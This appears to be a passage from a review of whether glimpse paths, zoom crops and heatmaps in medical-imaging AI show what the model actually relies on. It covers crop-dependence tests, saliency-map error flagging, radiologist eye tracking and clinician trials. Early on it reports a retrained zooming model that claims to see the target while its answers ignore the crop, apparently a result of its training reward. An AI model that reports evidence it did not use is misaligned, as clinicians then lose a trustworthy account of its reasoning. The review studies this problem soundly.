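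A second clue is how much zooming improves accuracy. The first three models zoomed in on more than 94% of questions, but this improved their accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points and sometimes reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on one benchmark, while its false reports of seeing the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that training rewarded correct answers to questions the model could already answer from the whole image, so it didn't need to use the crop. They trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions that it answered better with the right crop than without it, and both kinds of error were low. A glimpse model with a context view could likewise be trained on films that it can't classify from the blurred view alone.

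*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tests dependence more directly. It puts mistakes into the model's written reasoning in one condition and replaces the model's crops with wrong regions in another, then checks whether the final answer changes. This can distinguish a model that uses its crops from one that follows its written reasoning.

*EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026) compared the crops a model chose in medical images with central and random crops. The system asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question about the whole image. If the model's confidence is low, it chooses a region and answers again from the enlarged view. On SLAKE, a collection of questions about scans and X-rays, the system zoomed in for 181 of 416 questions, and 167 of those had an expert-marked region for comparison.

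| Crop | Average overlap with the expert's region | Calibration error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.216 |
| Centre | 0.267 | 0.279 | 0.205 |
| Random | 0.128 | 0.275 | 0.207 |

Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, and selective risk measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower values are better for both. The model's own crops matched the expert's region more than twice as well as random crops did, but the answers were no more reliable. Raiaan and Fahad conclude that the model can find the relevant region but can't use it to revise its answers.

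That is the best published medical-imaging example of a model that zooms in on the right region but whose answers appear to depend little on the crop, though the evidence has gaps. The last two columns cover all 416 questions, including the 235 that involved no zoom, which dilutes any effect. Raiaan and Fahad don't report how many individual answers changed with the crop, and changes for better and worse could cancel out. The experts' regions also mark organs or large areas, so overlap with them doesn't show that the model found a lesion.

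Showing a model the relevant part of an image doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with crops that were certain to show the relevant place. In some of the brain scans, the brightness pattern of a tumour was replaced with the pattern from another type of MRI scan, and the model had to notice that the tumour no longer matched the brain around it. The model received the same question and scan each time, either alone or with a crop, enlargement or outline based on expert marks. Across the study's five kinds of images, crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

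### An order for the tests

Most of these tests need only a trained model and a set of marked films, so researchers can leave the expensive retraining until last. A sensible order for a medical glimpse model would be:

1. Fix how the model produces a path, then compare its hit rate with that of paths borrowed from similar patients.
2. Edit the film outside every patch and replay the path. Any change in the output means that the classifier has another source of information.
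3. Remove the lesion, once with the path replayed and once with the path free. Repeat both runs with a control edit inside another patch.
4. Run healthy films with paths from diseased and healthy donors. If the results differ, repeat the comparison with constant coordinates.
5. If there is a context view, exchange it between patients while replaying the path.
6. Insert nodules of several sizes at random places in healthy films.
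7. Retrain with random and fixed glimpses, and judge all the chosen patches with one common network.

The next table shows how to interpret the hit rate and the replayed removal test together. Hits are "high" if the hit rate is clearly above that of borrowed paths. Dependence is "high" if removing the lesion while replaying the same path lowers the output much more than the control edit does.

| Hits | Dependence | Likely explanation | What to check next |
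|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The classifier uses the lesion in its glimpses | Whether other evidence matters more |
| High | Low | The path reaches the lesion, but the classifier relies on something else | Donor paths, coordinates, context view, other lesions |
| Low | High | The lesion reaches the classifier by another route, or the hit rule is too strict | Wide patches, context view |
| Low | Low | The classifier relies on something else, which the path may help to identify | Edits at the places the model visits most |

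An invented example shows why the replay matters. Suppose only the policy receives a model's context view, and the model's sharp patches reach the nodule on 140 of 200 films, or 70%. Borrowed paths reach it on 30%, so the model's hit rate is high by comparison. The table below gives the average probabilities of "lesion" in this example, and its first five rows cover the 140 films on which the model reached the nodule.

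| Film | Path | Probability of "lesion" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Own | 0.80 |
| Nodule removed | Original path replayed | 0.74 |
| Nodule removed | Free | 0.50 |
| Control edit | Original path replayed | 0.78 |
| Control edit | Free | 0.77 |
| Healthy | From a healthy donor | 0.21 |
| Healthy | From a diseased donor | 0.55 |
| Healthy, constant coordinates | From a healthy donor | 0.22 |
| Healthy, constant coordinates | From a diseased donor | 0.25 |

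With the path free, removing the nodule lowers the probability by 0.30 and the control edit lowers it by 0.03, a net fall of 0.27. With the path replayed, the falls are 0.06 and 0.02, so the nodule's pixels in the patches account for only 0.04 of that net fall. The free-path test alone would therefore overstate how much the classifier depends on those pixels. The model belongs in the row with high hits and low dependence.

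On healthy films, a diseased donor's path raises the probability of a lesion from 0.21 to 0.55, and constant coordinates remove nearly all of that difference. The nodule therefore affects this model's diagnosis mainly because the policy detects it in the blurred view and chooses locations that themselves raise the probability. If the sharp patch showed that a suspicious shadow was only a nipple, the model would probably still answer "lesion", although a doctor who saw the path would reasonably assume that the model had examined the shadow up close.

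## Whether attention on the lesion means the diagnosis is right

A model can look at a nodule, base its answer on that region and still be wrong. It may mistake the nodule for the end of a rib, or a harmless shadow for a nodule. On one Camelyon16 slide, the model looked at a micro-metastasis but still misclassified the slide. A doctor who sees an attention path beside a diagnosis mostly wants to know whether to accept the diagnosis.

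Many radiologists expect such displays to help. One interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said that a heatmap boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw". In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), the researchers expected a heatmap to let readers judge whether the output comes from the appropriate part of the X-ray. Developers also see a use for heatmaps. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) want such systems to provide "interpretable evidence" for their conclusions, including heatmaps.

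A path can help a doctor decide whether to trust a model's answer only if right and wrong answers tend to come with different paths. Suppose 36% of a model's "lesion" answers are right, and the doctor calls a path plausible if it visits a place where a lesion could be. The table shows how much a plausible path should raise the doctor's trust in a "lesion" answer.

| Right answers with a plausible path | Wrong answers with a plausible path | Chance that an answer with a plausible path is right |
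|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 90% | 45% | 53% |
| 90% | 10% | 84% |

In the first row, a plausible path doesn't help a doctor judge whether the diagnosis is right, even though nine in ten right answers have one. In the other rows, it helps only if it adds information to the model's confidence score, which takes no extra work to display. The relation between plausible paths and right answers also has to be the same at the doctor's hospital as it was where the developers measured it, and the doctor has to notice an implausible path and act on it.

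In the clinic, nobody has marked the lesion in advance, so the doctor can't check whether the glimpse path reached it. If the model reports a lesion on a healthy film, the path crosses some shadow. The doctor can see that the shadow is in a plausible place, but has to read the film to decide what the shadow is.

### Heatmaps as a warning of errors

The closest large test used saliency maps, the heatmaps that researchers compute for networks that read the whole film. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vision transformer divides the film into 400 squares and relates them to one another. The researchers tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 films from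 Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

Each film-finding pair counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per network. A network flagged a finding when its score for that finding passed a threshold chosen on NIH films. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to warn about.

The heatmaps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 Stanford findings, the heatmap's peak fell inside the expert outline for 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Points chosen by radiologists fell inside it for 88.8%. The convolutional network's peak landed on 96.4% of the enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of the thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

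To measure how plausible a heatmap was, the researchers calculated

E = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the film that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of a film and contains 93% of the heatmap, E is 1.55. A heatmap spread evenly over the film gives an E of 1. The convolutional network's median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect flags.

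They then tested whether E could pick out the wrong flags. In the next table, the AUC measures how well a score ranks right flags above wrong ones. "Margin" is how far the network's output was above its threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding E to an error detector that already used the margin and how closely the network's outputs for the film and its mirror image agreed. They had fitted this detector on NIH patients.

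| Convolutional network | AUC of E | AUC of the margin | Change in AUC from adding E |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Adding E raised the transformer's AUC by at most 0.005. The upper confidence limit for the gain was below 0.011 for both networks at all three sites.

In Hanoi, E contained some information about errors, but adding it made the detector worse. At NIH, flags with more plausible heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat plausibility as a sign of error. In Hanoi, this relation was reversed. The researchers think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings, because E was almost useless within single findings at both sites. When they refitted the detector on Hanoi films, it treated plausibility as a sign that a flag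 was correct, but it still did not improve measurably.

The margin, by contrast, helped modestly everywhere. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margin lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible heatmaps lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by plausibility was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

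One result, however, suggests that attention on the lesion is linked to a correct diagnosis. At Stanford, the convolutional network's heatmap peaked on 68.7% of the marked findings that the network flagged, compared with 54.1% of all marked findings. This would be expected if the network's correct flags are based on the lesions. Large, obvious findings may explain part of the difference, because they are easier both for the network to flag and for the heatmap's peak to land on. The comparison also covers only real findings, so it can't show whether a well-placed heatmap rules out a false alarm. The transformer showed the opposite pattern, with its heatmap peaking on 15.1% of the marked findings it flagged, compared with 36.8% of all marked findings.

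Heatmaps also helped somewhat in detecting missed findings. When a network had not flagged a finding, a heatmap concentrated in the chest often meant that the network had come close to flagging a real one. After the researchers refitted the detector with labelled films from the new site, adding E raised the AUC for missed findings by 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. A hospital would need its own labelled films for this, and the researchers think it would gain more by using them to adjust the thresholds.

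Applying these results to glimpse paths is an inference. A heatmap counted as plausible if it lay within the chest, even if it missed the lesion, so a map centred on the wrong lung could score as well as one centred on the nodule. The convolutional network's heatmap is also more closely tied to its answer than a glimpse path is. Before the negative values are removed, the map adds up to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scale factor, so it isn't independent evidence that the score is right. A glimpse path records the sequence of locations the policy selected, and could in principle contain information about errors that the final score lacks.

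But the researchers' explanation for the failure probably applies to paths too. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so a model that wrongly reports a nodule will usually have looked at a plausible place. RAMAF's accuracy on the harder task also stayed at 0.61 even though its glimpses were better aimed.

### Lesions that radiologists looked at and missed

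Radiologists also look at lesions without reporting them. In early eye-tracking experiments, Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest films for nodules, and counted a nodule as fixated if the gaze came within 2.8° of it. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, that is about 3 cm in every direction, close to the reach of the sharp patch in Pesce and colleagues' model.

Kundel and Nodine then sorted the misses by how long the gaze had stayed. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their results:

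| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never fixated the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | Fixated it for less than 600 ms | about 25% |
| Decision | Fixated it for longer | about 45% |

About 70% of the missed nodules had therefore been fixated. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports a figure of about 90% from a study by Samuel and colleagues. It also casts doubt on using a single time limit to separate recognition errors from decision errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. This doesn't affect the 70% figure, which depends only on whether the gaze came near the nodule.

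Some of those fixations must have been chance hits, since a radiologist who searches both lungs thoroughly will look near almost everything. But the time spent on missed nodules suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation and that something about the nodules held the radiologists' gaze. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that the gaze stayed on missed nodules for more than a second in 65% of cases, and for 3.1 seconds on average when it reached them. Radiologists correctly dismissed healthy areas within the first second 50% to 80% of the time.

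The proportions depend on the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT, where structures don't overlap as they do on a chest film. But when readers viewed a virtual flight through the colon, they almost always looked at the lesions they missed. So we shouldn't expect the 70% for nodules on chest films to hold elsewhere.

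In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. 83% did not see the gorilla, although most of those had looked straight at it. A gorilla isn't a disease, and the radiologists had not been asked to look for one. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, found five radiology studies of this kind, and some used findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass.

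These experiments show that looking at a lesion isn't enough for a correct reading, even for experts. They don't tell us how often a glimpse model fails in the same way, and the comparison breaks down in several places:

- People take in more than the point they look at. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* describes a useful field of view, the area that a person can attend to without moving the eyes, which researchers often set at 5° across for flat medical images. A radiologist, unlike a strict glimpse model, may also notice something further out and then turn to it.
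- A glimpse has no duration. The model processes every patch in the same number of steps, so there is no equivalent of the 600 ms rule. Researchers can instead check how the model's output changes after each glimpse, which nobody can do with a radiologist.
- Radiologists look for several things at once. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that they are trained to report findings outside the main purpose of an examination, whereas a model trained to answer "lesion" or "normal" has no output for anything else.
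- A radiologist's fixation doesn't show what the radiologist was checking. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, labelled the same gaze recordings in three ways, because they couldn't rule out any of three accounts of how radiologists search.

The eye-tracking experiments also concern missed lesions, while a doctor using a model has to catch false alarms too.

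### What clinicians do with an explanation

Unlike an automatic score such as E, clinicians can look at the highlighted place and judge it for themselves. It takes experiments to find out whether this protects them from a bad model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the most demanding study, a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real case histories, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were failing, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI models they used were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of where the model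 was looking.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and the difference could easily be chance. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. But a heatmap should have exposed these errors. Some maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. A clinician had to notice this and work out that the model was relying on age instead of the lungs.

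Other trials are more encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024), radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) was 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's predictions and 83.8% for those who also saw heatmaps. Both groups identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain must have come from X-rays without lesions, where accuracy works out to about 68% without heatmaps and 77% with them. The heatmaps seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms.

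That result can be reconciled with the other two studies. A heatmap over a harmless vessel is perfectly plausible by the E measure, but a radiologist who looks at the spot can recognise the vessel. The radiologist gets the useful information from the film and uses the heatmap only to find where to look. But the participants in the Michigan trial weren't radiologists, and they had to reason about the model to catch the error.

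Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues' 2026 trial, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, also supports the use of heatmaps. Six radiologists read 200 examinations once alone, once with AI advice, and once with AI advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the advice by one category of suspicion. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered version in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

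There are two reasons to discount that halving. First, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that the heatmap session came last for everyone. If so, the radiologists had already seen every image twice and had more experience of the faulty advice. Second, the researchers altered the advice, not the model. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they may have contradicted the false advice. A real error would not create that contradiction, because a model that classifies a shadow as cancer would highlight the shadow.

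Explanations did not help doctors diagnose skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested several kinds, including heatmaps, on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the doctors did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Lay people did better with every kind of explanation, but largely because they deferred to the AI. People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion.

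Results across the literature are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six reported no effect and two reported harm. In one experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

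The explanations doctors prefer don't necessarily keep them from trusting a wrong diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a bounding box with a written report as the best form of explanation, but half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanations tested.

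All these trials used heatmaps or other explanations, not glimpse paths. A path may be more persuasive than a heatmap because it looks like a colleague's search.

### The case for showing paths all the same

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that an explanation can be worth showing even if it can't justify the model's output. It may still help doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones, as in Senoner and colleagues' trial, or give them evidence for their own decision. On this view, we should judge a path by how well doctors perform with it, not by whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning. That standard suits a display meant to help someone read a film, but not one meant to show that the diagnosis is right.

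The simplest use of a heatmap or glimpse path is to catch gross errors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists heatmaps that highlighted surgical staples, pen marks and traces of the scanner. A strict glimpse path that misses the lungs entirely is stronger evidence of such an error than a heatmap that does. The Michigan trial suggests that software should warn of these errors, since clinicians may not react to a strange picture. Such warnings might be rare, though. About half or more of the flags from Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria's convolutional network were wrong, but fewer than 3% of all its flags had a heatmap less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be.

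A path can also show radiologists where to look again. The review of lung cancer detection describes radiologists whose performance improved by 16% when they reread an image with their own longest fixations marked. They had often stared at the nodules they missed, so the marks gave them another chance to catch them. Marking places chosen by a model might help in the same way. In an eye-tracking study reported in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With AI support, they spent more time looking at the real lesions and detected cancer more accurately.

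Doctors who see where a model looked may stop looking elsewhere. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study in which Adnan Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reading mammograms with AI assistance. When the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancer cases less often and for less time. A glimpse path that crosses both lungs and ends in "normal" could have the same effect, even if its patches missed much of each lung.

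Doctors can reduce that risk by reading the film before they see the path. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) notes that this order preserves the radiologist's usual search. The order also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that early explanations increase reliance. With a strict glimpse model, the display could also shade the parts of the lungs that no patch covered, because the model had no input from them.

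Developers and hospitals can learn more from paths by studying many patients together. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing explanations across true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. For a glimpse model, this could reveal that false positives often occur after the model looks at a pacemaker, which no single path would show. The checklist warns that correct and incorrect cases may overlap, so such a pattern would need to be tested by editing the films.

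An audit of this kind can also miss serious failures. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found that, with all findings pooled, the convolutional network's heatmaps were as concentrated on the chest for Stanford's films as for NIH's, although they were less concentrated for five of six individual findings. But the share of patients with fluid in the lung tissue whom the network flagged fell from 42% at NIH to under 1% at Stanford, because its threshold no longer suited the films.
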